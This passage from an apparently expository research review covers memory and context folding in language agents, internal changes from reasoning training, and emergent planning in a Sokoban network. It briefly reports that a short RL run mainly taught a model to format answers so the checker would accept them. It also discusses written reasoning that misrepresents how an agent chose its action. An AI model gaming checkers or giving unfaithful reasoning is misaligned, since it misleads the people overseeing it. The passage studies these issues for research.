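Rewarding the outcome alone did not teach the agent to fold well. Under plain GRPO its BrowseComp-Plus accuracy rose from 42.0% to 56.7%, but its main thread almost doubled in length, to about 22,000 tokens, and it finished fewer tasks within its limits. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties, Q, to the success reward R:

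credit = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − group mean) / group standard deviation

The function "clip" keeps the sum between 0 and 1. Once the main thread fills half the window, Q is −1 for everything the agent writes there, except for the turns that open a branch. If a second model judges that a branch strayed from its subtask, Q is −0.2 for that branch. In the earlier GRPO example, with two successes in eight attempts, unpenalized tokens in a successful attempt get +1.73. Tokens in a branch that strayed get +1.27, and tokens penalized for overfilling the main thread get −0.58, the same as tokens in a failed attempt. With these penalties, the main thread shrank to about 7,800 tokens and accuracy reached 62.0%.

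The agent learned to fold as one policy, but people had to specify much of what counts as good folding. The behavior still generalized beyond its training conditions. The agent trained with at most ten branches but opened 32.6 on average when Sun and colleagues gave it 50 questions at once.

### When the agent writes what it will read

Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, object that such methods treat a summary as one more action. A search engine supplies the observation that follows a search query, but a summary becomes part of what the agent reads next, so training that changes how the agent summarises also changes the inputs it acts on. They argue that standard policy-gradient training assumes observations do not depend on the policy in this way. A few bad summaries could then start a spiral in which later steps fail for lack of information, the next update learns from those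 failures, and the summaries get worse.

The theoretical claim is too strong. In most reinforcement learning problems, actions affect what the agent sees next; a different search query, for example, returns different pages. Policy-gradient methods allow for this by sampling new attempts as the policy changes, and Memory-as-Action treats a context edit as an ordinary step from one state to another. The worry about a spiral is more convincing, because a summary affects every later decision.

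FoldAct has three remedies. The first computes separate training losses for summaries and for other actions, because summaries that make up 10% of the tokens would otherwise get only about 10% of the training signal. The second saves computation by training on a random half of the turns. The third, a consistency loss, deals with the spiral:

L_consistency = D_KL(π_θ(· | s_t) ‖ π_θ(· | h_t))

Here s_t is the shortened context and h_t is the full history, which the program stores for this comparison. The loss measures how differently the model would continue from the two. In a made-up example, the agent gives 90% probability to opening a page and 10% to searching again when it reads the shortened context, but 50% to each when it reads the full history. The loss is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. This is a reasonable way to define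 a good summary, because the loss is low when the agent would act the same with the summary as with everything it replaced.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Without the consistency loss, the model began producing long, repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. Adding the loss kept training stable but made each step take almost ten times as long. It also raised one standard accuracy score from 34.9 to 38.5 on HotpotQA, which contains multi-step questions, but lowered it from 33.3 to 32.9 on PopQA, which asks about less well-known facts.

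### What folding adds before and after training

Collapse is not inevitable. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning for 222 steps without a consistency loss, and accuracy held up. Their agent, built on Qwen3-8B, answers questions about whole books, some of them 2.5 million tokens long, while holding no more than 20,000 tokens in context. It searches the book and can write a note at any time. During training, the agent used only compaction, which replaces a full context window with a new one containing the task and the saved notes. Folding, first used in testing, also keeps the turns since the latest note.

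The table gives accuracy in per cent at three stages of training, first with a single window and then with folding.

| Model | Single window | With folding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.6 | 32.6 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 34.4 | 46.6 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 58.6 | 66.9 | 8.3 |

The untrained model gains little because it rarely fills its window and usually has no useful notes when it does. The fine-tuned model gains the most, but it also ran out of space most often, in 40% of attempts. The gain therefore depends on both how often an agent needs a second window and how good its notes are.

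Zhang, Hwang and colleagues compared the two schemes directly, using a version trained without confidence ratings. It scored 65.4% with compaction and 66.3% with folding, so the notes still worked under a rule that the agent had not been trained with. The change is small, however, because the window starts with the task and the notes under both schemes.

As with Memory-as-Action, reinforcement learning needed examples to build on. When it started from the untrained model, compaction fell to almost nothing within 20 steps and did not recover. Large models did not take notes on their own either. In a sample of test questions, GPT-5.5 never used the note tool, even though its instructions described it.

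### A separate memory agent

The older design, in which memory is a separate component, is still in use. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, left the acting agent unchanged and ran a second model beside it. At each step, the second model reads the last eight messages and updates a bank of facts and past attempts. It then sends the acting agent either a short reminder or nothing. In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary member. The agent paid compensation when it ran alone, but with the second model running it received a reminder to go by the records.

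The memory agent was Claude Opus 4.6, prompted but given no special training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and τ²-Bench, which tests customer service.

| Acting agent | Terminal-Bench, alone | Terminal-Bench, with memory | τ²-Bench, alone | τ²-Bench, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6 | 45.9 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
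| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5 | 45.9 | 66.2 | 68.7 |

Sonnet's larger gains may come partly from the help of a stronger model. When Opus was used in both roles, the gain on Terminal-Bench was two tasks out of 85.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the stored memory was responsible. They removed the bank but let the second model keep sending advice based on recent messages. Sonnet's score on τ²-Bench fell only slightly, from 61.2% to 60.8%, when every task counted equally. When each of the three service domains counted equally, it fell from 64.3% to 61.0%, because results got much worse on airline tasks but improved on telecom tasks. Much of the apparent benefit of memory may therefore come from having a second model monitor the first.

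The component that manages context can also be trained separately, much as AI-SearchPlanner trained only a planner. Before training for this role, Qwen3.5-27B made a frozen acting agent perform slightly worse on the validation tasks. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it raised the same agent's Terminal-Bench score from 37.6% to 41.1%.

### The store and the skill of using it

In these agents, "memory" refers to both the stored text available for later decisions and the skill of deciding what to keep, when to shorten it and when to look something up.

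The store qualifies as a functional part. Anyone can read it, and researchers can edit or delete it without changing the model's weights. Removing it has the expected effect in MEMENTO, where the trained agent loses 8.3 points if it has to stop at one window. As with AgentFlow's planner, the label fits because people built the part. An edited context also fits the agent-framework sense of "working memory", the information available for the current decision. But the agent may not act on a fact in the store, and Wu and colleagues designed their reminders for cases where a fact is still in the transcript but no longer affects what the agent does.

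*ACM* (2026), by Li, Ming and colleagues, allows a rough comparison of the gains from an external memory store and from training. Its agent can shorten its context while code saves the original messages to disk, where the agent can query them later. Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.0% on BrowseComp-Plus as a plain agent, 63.5% with these tools and no change to its weights, and 72.7% after training to match a larger model's word choices. That training also covered searching and answering, so the second gain cannot be attributed entirely to better memory management.

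Zhang, Gui and colleagues (*Learning to Remember*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one policy, with the same weights throughout, to fill a memory bank before it knows the questions and later answer from it. The reward for filling the bank is mainly the average success of those answers. The system averaged 75.9% across 13 benchmarks, compared with 62.6% without the stage that fills the bank and 59.7% without reinforcement learning. Both the memory bank and the training matter, but the training changes how the agent answers as well as how it remembers, so the second comparison doesn't isolate its effect on memory.

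The evidence for a learned memory skill in Memory-as-Action, Context-Folding, FoldAct and MEMENTO is behavioural. It includes scores, context lengths and counts of memory actions, but no probes or interventions on activations. The 14-billion-parameter Memory-as-Action model tends to delete either about two records while still working on a question or about six after finishing one. This pattern hints at a dedicated mechanism for deleting records, but a network that uses the same features to choose deletions, queries and answers could also produce it.

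Agents can learn to succeed at a task without learning to manage their context well. When MEMENTO's training skipped the examples, the model reached 57.5% but stopped compacting its context, and plain GRPO made the Context-Folding agent more accurate but worse at folding. This suggests that the two abilities are partly independent, but a single set of weights can get better at one behaviour and worse at another without having a separate part for each. To find such a part, researchers would need to locate activations that predict which records the agent is about to delete, change them, and check that the agent deletes different records but still searches and answers as well as before.

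## What training for reasoning changes inside a model

Researchers have run intervention experiments of this kind on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Comparing such a model with its base model, the version before reasoning training, can show whether training built new internal parts or changed when the model uses parts it already had.

The changes may depend on the training method. Some reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, while others are distilled, meaning fine-tuned to imitate text from a stronger reasoning model. For example, DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, then used R1's text to fine-tune the smaller R1-Distill models. The distilled models may reproduce habits that R1 learned from rewards, but they were not trained on rewards themselves, so they give only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.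 Most of this research also concerns mathematics and puzzles, not agents that search or call tools.

### A hybrid of two models

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a base model could reason well if a reasoning model was used only to select which reasoning step it should take at each point. They built this hybrid of the two models in three stages.

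1. *Sorting the behaviours.* The reasoning model answers about 12,000 questions, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence it writes. A very small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. Another language model reads examples and names each category, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Answer Declaration".
2. *Fitting the vectors.* The base model reads the reasoning model's text, and the researchers note where it would have chosen a different next token. For each category they fit one steering vector that makes the reasoning model's choice more likely when code adds it to the base model's residual stream. A small extra network learns how strongly to apply it.
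3. *Generating an answer.* Both models predict each token. If they agree, the hybrid keeps the token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category, code adds that category's vector to the base model, and the base model chooses the token.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

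On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap between the other two. The table gives this percentage for MATH500, GSM8K (school word problems) and Hendrycks-MATH (another sample of competition problems). The ORZ (Open-Reasoner-Zero) models learned through reinforcement learning alone.

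| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ORZ models, average | Reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 71.9 | 73.5 |
| Four R1-Distill models, average | Distillation | 11.9 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

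The ORZ average across all three benchmarks is 76%. The abstract gives 11% for the distilled models, but that matches their average only if QwQ-32B is included; without it, the average is about 8%. The 32-billion-parameter rows are the fairest comparison because all three models started from Qwen2.5-32B. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also changes the behaviours themselves.

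Control experiments on two ORZ models support part of this. The full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. It recovered only 20 to 28% when the category at each steered position was chosen at random, and it did worse than the base model when random directions replaced the fitted vectors.

The experiment may still overstate how much the base model knew. The reasoning models were told to reason step by step, while the base model and the hybrid got only the question. Venhoff and colleagues left out the instruction so that the prompt would not itself bring out reasoning, but some of the gap between the base and reasoning models may then come from prompting, and steering could easily close that part. The steering vectors probably did not supply the answers, because the researchers fitted them on other problems. Venhoff and colleagues also argue that the vectors could not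 have done so because the ORZ hybrids steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens, but even 60 choices among 15 categories can carry over 200 bits, far more than a numerical answer needs.

The "Step-by-Step Planning" category for ORZ-1.5B accounts for about a sixth of the steered positions. This does not establish that the model has a planner, because the category groups sentences that look like planning, and the benchmarks measure whether the whole set of vectors improves answers, not whether this vector alone makes the model plan.

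### A direction for backtracking

Backtracking means dropping a line of reasoning and trying another, often after a word like "wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied it in the distilled model R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The distilled model wrote reasoning for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the same text through the base model and recorded its activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They computed a direction by subtraction:

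v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

Adding v made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but did not have this effect on the base model. A second direction, taken from the distilled model's own activations, also worked only in the distilled model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

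The base model therefore represented something useful for backtracking before any reasoning training. This signal affects later computation in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have reused an old representation and built a new response to it. The hybrid experiment recovered almost none of the gap between the same two models, as one would expect if the base model lacked the machinery to act on such signals. But Venhoff and colleagues caution that low recovery could also mean they fitted the vectors poorly.

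It is unclear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may be a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. It does not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", and it is active throughout the text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby. The model also sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model, and random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though less than the direction did. On the four tests for a functional part, the direction does well on predicted change and badly on readout. The name "backtracking direction" fits its effect in this model but may not describe the information it carries.

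### Which weights reinforcement learning alters

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights effectively unchanged and in some cases updates as little as 5% of them. This does not by itself show that the updated weights form a reasoning module.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more careful measure and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Some of these weights appear unchanged only because of rounding. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves the stored value unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, most of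 the apparent sparsity disappeared.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the measure. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, Zhu and colleagues report 53.8%, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report 77.4%. The second figure uses a fixed cut-off, which can easily miss small changes to small weights.

Training five models from the same base model, with different data and methods, changed many of the same weights. In one part of a middle layer, 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Wu and colleagues found that separate runs nevertheless push the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Both findings can be true because runs can change the same weights in different ways. For example, if one run changes two weights by +1 and +1, and another changes them by +1 and −1, both runs change the same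 weights, but the cosine similarity between their changes is zero.

Wu and colleagues found that merging the weights of two models trained with reinforcement learning lowered their accuracy on GSM8K, while merging two fine-tuned models improved it. Separate training runs may therefore produce different internal solutions to the same task, and a part found in one trained agent may be missing from another with the same base model. But the runs in this comparison also differed in their training recipes, and very different weight changes can produce similar behaviour.

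### Attention heads and features

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits before and during training. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on written solutions steadily added active attention heads, most of which stayed active. With GRPO, a few heads became active, and many of them later became inactive. These changes roughly followed changes in the reward.

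Park and colleagues call these "reasoning heads", but the results of their interventions are mixed. Switching off such heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one question out of 30. Doing the same in the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. In the base model, they halved the output of heads that had emerged during GRPO. The AIME score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but scores on two other mathematics benchmarks rose. Heads that have opposite effects on different mathematics tests are hard to describe as general parts for reasoning.

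Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the same sparse features through 13 checkpoints of early reinforcement learning, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* reports that only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers, and that the ones that grew stronger mainly tracked formatting, such as the start of a new step. Adding those features to the untrained model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. The short training run had mostly taught the model to present answers so that the checker would accept them.

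Training for 2,000 more steps had a larger effect, raising accuracy without regard to format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning, and removing them substantially reduced mathematical accuracy. But injecting them into the base model recovered only a little of the gain from training, so reasoning probably depends on a sequence of computations that a constant intervention cannot supply. The hybrid model may have done better because it changed its vectors as the solution progressed.

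In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked for signs of strategy in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO to play noughts and crosses. The trained models chose a best move in 27 to 76% of positions, while the untrained models did so in at most 8%, even when forced to use the right format. During training, the stage of the game became much more prominent in the middle layers of the best model, but strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, stayed weakly represented. This measure of prominence reflects how strongly each concept organises the activations, so it could miss a planner that uses a less prominent signal.

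Nagar and Tan also found that the model did not act on all the information it contained. Probes at every layer could perfectly distinguish impossible boards from legal ones, but the model kept playing ordinary moves on the impossible boards.

### New procedures from old steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, dispute the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules and then applied GRPO. Suppose the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". The model can then shorten "bae" in two steps:

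bae → bc → a

The model can also write "bae → a" in one step, a shortcut that it did not learn in pretraining. The harder problems require such shortcuts because the full solution does not fit within the model's 256-token output limit.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became more common during training, and the model used them again on other problems. This result does not prove that the pretrained model could never have found a solution. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts only about 10% of the time:

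1 − 0.9999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.10

Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, gave a similar result on logic circuits. Abdulsalam and colleagues first fine-tuned it to remove one logic gate at a time. Training it further with GRPO then led it to combine several removals in one step. In 7 of 9 test circuits, it also applied a shortcut that training had never required, replacing "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X. This suggests it had learned an operation and not just a list of strings.

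Du and colleagues found the opposite pattern on GSM8K. They took 29 problems that a base model got wrong on its first choice but right after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. It already succeeded in about a quarter of single attempts, so it needed no new method. Abdulsalam and colleagues, by contrast, designed problems that the old steps could not solve in the space available. Reinforcement learning may therefore build new procedures mainly when a task cannot be solved without them and pretraining has supplied the steps to build them from. In the string task, shortcuts did not develop reliably when the pretraining data rarely contained several shortening steps in a row. Abdulsalam and colleagues' evidence comes from the models' written output, so it does not show whether a shortcut has its own component inside the model.

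### Where the planning happens

A reasoning model often writes out an explicit plan. The plan might guide what the model does next, or it might describe a choice that the model's activations had already determined, so its presence doesn't establish that the text functions as the planner.

The hybrid experiment suggests that the generated text itself helps the model reach correct answers. Steering a small share of tokens changed the course of long solutions, and the steered words stayed in the model's context. In one example, the hybrid generated text questioning its first result, tried other values and found the right answer, which the base model had missed. But the text may not be the only cause, because the altered activations at the steered positions can also influence later tokens.

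The shortcuts in the string task show how intermediate steps can disappear from a model's written reasoning. In "bae → a", the intermediate string "bc" never appears. The model might compute it internally, or it might have learned the combined rule as a single step. A reward for the final answer gives the model no incentive to write "bc" down, and a length limit encourages it to leave the string out.

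A readable plan is therefore weak evidence of how an agent plans. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the link between a model's internal computation and its written reasoning from the link between that reasoning and an outside monitor. For agents, it adds a third link, from reasoning to action. Suppose an agent's activations determine that it will open an airline's policy page, and the agent then writes a justification that played no part in the choice. A monitor could still predict the action from the text, even though the text misrepresents how the agent chose it.

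To look for a planner, researchers have to examine a model's activations as well as its text. They have found that a model can plan words before writing them, and that Claude can reason silently in a shared workspace called the J-space.

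## A planner found inside a Sokoban-playing network

The clearest example of a planner that nobody designed comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network learned the game entirely through reinforcement learning and is not a language model. Researchers have read its plans, changed them, and traced much of the planning to particular weights.

A Sokoban player moves around a small grid of floor and walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make a level unsolvable. The player earns 1 point for each box that reaches a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

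Some game-playing systems, such as MuZero, plan with two separate components: a model that predicts the result of each move and a search procedure that uses the model to compare sequences of moves. A model-free agent has neither component. Its network takes in the board and produces a move, and it learns only from rewards. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether such an agent could learn to plan without them.

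### The DRC network

Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one move to the next. The most studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. A layer's state is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. At each tick, the layer updates each square's numbers based on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. It also receives a summary of the whole board, which lets information travel faster. The design has no part built specifically for routes or search, but the grid gives the network a convenient place to store information about each square.

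After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent built to simulate future moves. The DRC also solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start. An agent that only reacted to the board should gain nothing from seeing the same board for longer. But Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, such as making good use of extra time, so their results did not show what the network was computing.

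### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC that they had trained for 250 million steps. They guessed that it would store its plan as labels on individual squares, and tested two kinds of label:

- *Agent approach direction:* whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction.
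- *Box push direction:* whether the agent will push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction.

Each label is "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". If the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one down, the first two squares on the box's route get "right", the third gets "down", and the square where the box ends up gets "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the level ended.

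Bush and colleagues' simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. Since most squares are labelled "never", a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting that label. They therefore used F1 scores, which are high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and rarely applies the label wrongly. Averaged over the five labels, the scores were 80 to 86% for agent directions and 87 to 93% for box directions, depending on the layer. Baseline probes given the same square of the raw board scored 23% and 25%, respectively. Adding the neighbouring squares raised these scores to only 46% and 52%.

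Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the agent's action one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The plan seems to be a map of arrows on the board, and the agent follows the arrow at its current position.

The researchers decoded this map after every tick and could see the plan develop. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they join. Sometimes the network first routes two boxes to the same target and then switches one of them to another. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network rerouted around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the route changed in only some levels. Routes formed even on boards with no player.

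These are selected examples from handcrafted levels, but the averages show the same pattern. When the agent had to wait for five steps, its decoded plan matched its later behaviour better over successive ticks. The agent also began to solve more levels with extra time at about the same stage of training as its plans became readable.

### One level, step by step

The level below is a simplified version of a type that Bush and colleagues designed to test for planning. A is the agent, each B is a box, and each o is a target.

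```
###########
#   #######
# ABo   Bo#
#   #######
#   #######
###########
```

The agent should walk round the top of the near box, push it down out of the way, enter the corridor, and push the far box onto its target. It can then come back for the near box. The tempting first move, stepping right, would push the near box onto the near target but block the only entrance to the corridor, so the agent could no longer get behind the far box.

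When the corridor was 14 squares long, the agent failed if it had to act at once. After three ticks, its decoded plan was to step into the near box. With more time, the planned path grew backward from the far box along the corridor. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the near box aside. The agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors, two steps for 10-square corridors and three for 14-square corridors. This is good evidence for a search along the corridor, because a learned rule against blocking entrances would not need more time when the corridor was longer.

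The researchers could also replace the waiting time with an intervention. Without extra time, the agent solved none of 200 levels of this type. Adding the probe's vector for "the agent steps into the corridor" at the entrance square let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues ran their main intervention experiments on levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They steered the agent by adding the probes' vectors to its state, using "never" for squares on the short route and a direction for the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates with the probe scores, in per cent.

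| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent directions: probe score | 80 | 86 | 85 |
| Agent takes the long route | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same, with random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box directions: probe score | 87 | 93 | 87 |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same, with random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors often worked too, presumably because disturbing the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. The probe vectors did much better, most clearly for boxes at layer 3.

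Box directions are easiest to read at layer 2 but easiest to change at layer 3. The difference is larger in the corridor levels, where adding a box direction at layer 2 worked no better than adding a random vector, though adding an agent direction there worked well. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between planned movements at layer 2 or just after it, and updates the box routes at layer 3.

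### Interventions on hard levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC for 2 billion steps and tested it on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probes scored 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions, and could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

They found that they needed a more precise intervention to change behaviour on these levels. Bush and colleagues add the same vector whatever the network currently represents. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues make the smallest change that brings the probe's reading up to a chosen level α:

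new h = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p)

Here *h* is the network's state, *p* is the probe's vector for the desired direction, and h·p is the current reading. With α set to 30, a reading of 12 goes up by 18, while a reading of 34 does not change. The intervention also sets the readings for the other directions to zero.

| Label changed | Agent acts accordingly, average | Best of three alternatives |
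|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The second column counts a success if any of the three other directions works without leaving a box obviously stuck. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues introduced it because many of the failed interventions would have pushed a box into a position that made the level unsolvable. This explanation is plausible, but the higher score is weak evidence for it, because three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

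The scores for agent directions are much lower than Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90%, but the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues changed several squares at every step on levels with two clear routes, whereas this experiment changed only the current square on hard levels. Later work on the same network also found that agent directions affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

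The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level. This loses points, but it gives the network more ticks before a move that it cannot undo. Forcing the agent to wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles, and the decoded plan improved faster during circles than at comparable moments outside them. However, nobody has found a separate controller that decides when the network needs more time. A probe for whether the agent was walking in a circle had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes.

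### Planning in channels and kernels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler description of the plan that needs no probes. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, a map of one quantity across the board. Many channels stand for a direction. For example, when a "box right" channel is active on a square, the agent will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold planned routes.

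The weights between channels form kernels, small grids of numbers that determine how a square's neighbours affect it. By examining them, the researchers worked out much of the planning procedure:

1. Kernels that read the board activate the route channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other kernels extend each route by copying activation to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Those for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so routes turn mainly when they have to.
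3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension.
4. The extension kernels also carry negative values back along a route, which erases a dead end and lets another route take over.
5. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

An invented example shows how the last step works. Suppose "down" has a value of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5, and on each tick, each value falls by half of the other. After one tick they are 0.35 and 0.2, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.025, so a small lead becomes a clear decision. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues removed the network's actual weights between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

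They also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 route channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen route channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, and directly changing the agent channels did so in 53.2%. The earlier probes' best-case scores were 82.5% and 20.7%, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the probes had picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Some of the difference may be due to the levels, since the earlier scores came from hard levels and the new ones apparently from medium levels. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying its extension kernels by 1.4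 kept longer routes stable and allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found no sign that it compares the values of several complete plans, but they had low confidence in this conclusion. In the later account, the network represents competing routes at once and the stronger one wins, but strength does not measure a route's length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The same channels take part in proposing, evaluating and selecting, so CoALA's separate stages don't correspond to separate parts of this network.

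### Other networks that look ahead

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained a ResNet, an image-processing network that keeps no state between moves, to play Sokoban. A probe that read all its layers together scored 84.5% for box directions, but the best score from a single layer was 63.9%. Different layers may therefore hold different pieces of the plan, which could make a planner harder to locate than in the DRC. The ResNet had more than twice as many parameters as the DRC but solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with the DRC's 76.6%. The ResNet results include probe scores but no success rates for interventions, so they meet only the readout test.

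Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a much larger network, also looks ahead in certain positions when it chooses a move without an external search program. Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares much as a language model treats a token. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work on a version that takes only the current position as input, which makes patching simpler.

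Leela is weaker evidence than the DRC that planning can emerge without a planner to learn from. A tree search, which explores possible continuations, chose the moves in Leela's training games, so the network may have learned to imitate the search's results. Finding look-ahead in a network also doesn't mean that look-ahead determines the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in Leela, learned preferences for certain moves can override it.

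### How far this applies to language agents

The DRC's route channels pass the readout and predicted-change tests for a functional part. Separability is harder to judge because the channels make up more than half of the network's state, and the network has no task besides Sokoban that an intervention could disrupt. The planner works on many levels and on larger boards, but only in one game. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, but that network was trained separately, so this isn't evidence that one planner works in both games.

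Sokoban also made the planner unusually easy to find. The network's state has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. A language agent's plan to find a film's director and then the director's birthplace has no such obvious location. The DRC is also much smaller, with about 1.3 million parameters compared with 3 billion in the smaller Search-R1 model. Even in Sokoban, researchers who had probed only for a list of future moves might have concluded that the network had no plan.

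The training pressures differ as well. A wrong push in Sokoban can ruin a level, so training rewards planning before the first move. A search agent can usually recover from a poor query by trying another, and it can write its plan in its context. Language agents also start from a model pretrained on a large amount of text, whereas the DRC started from random weights.

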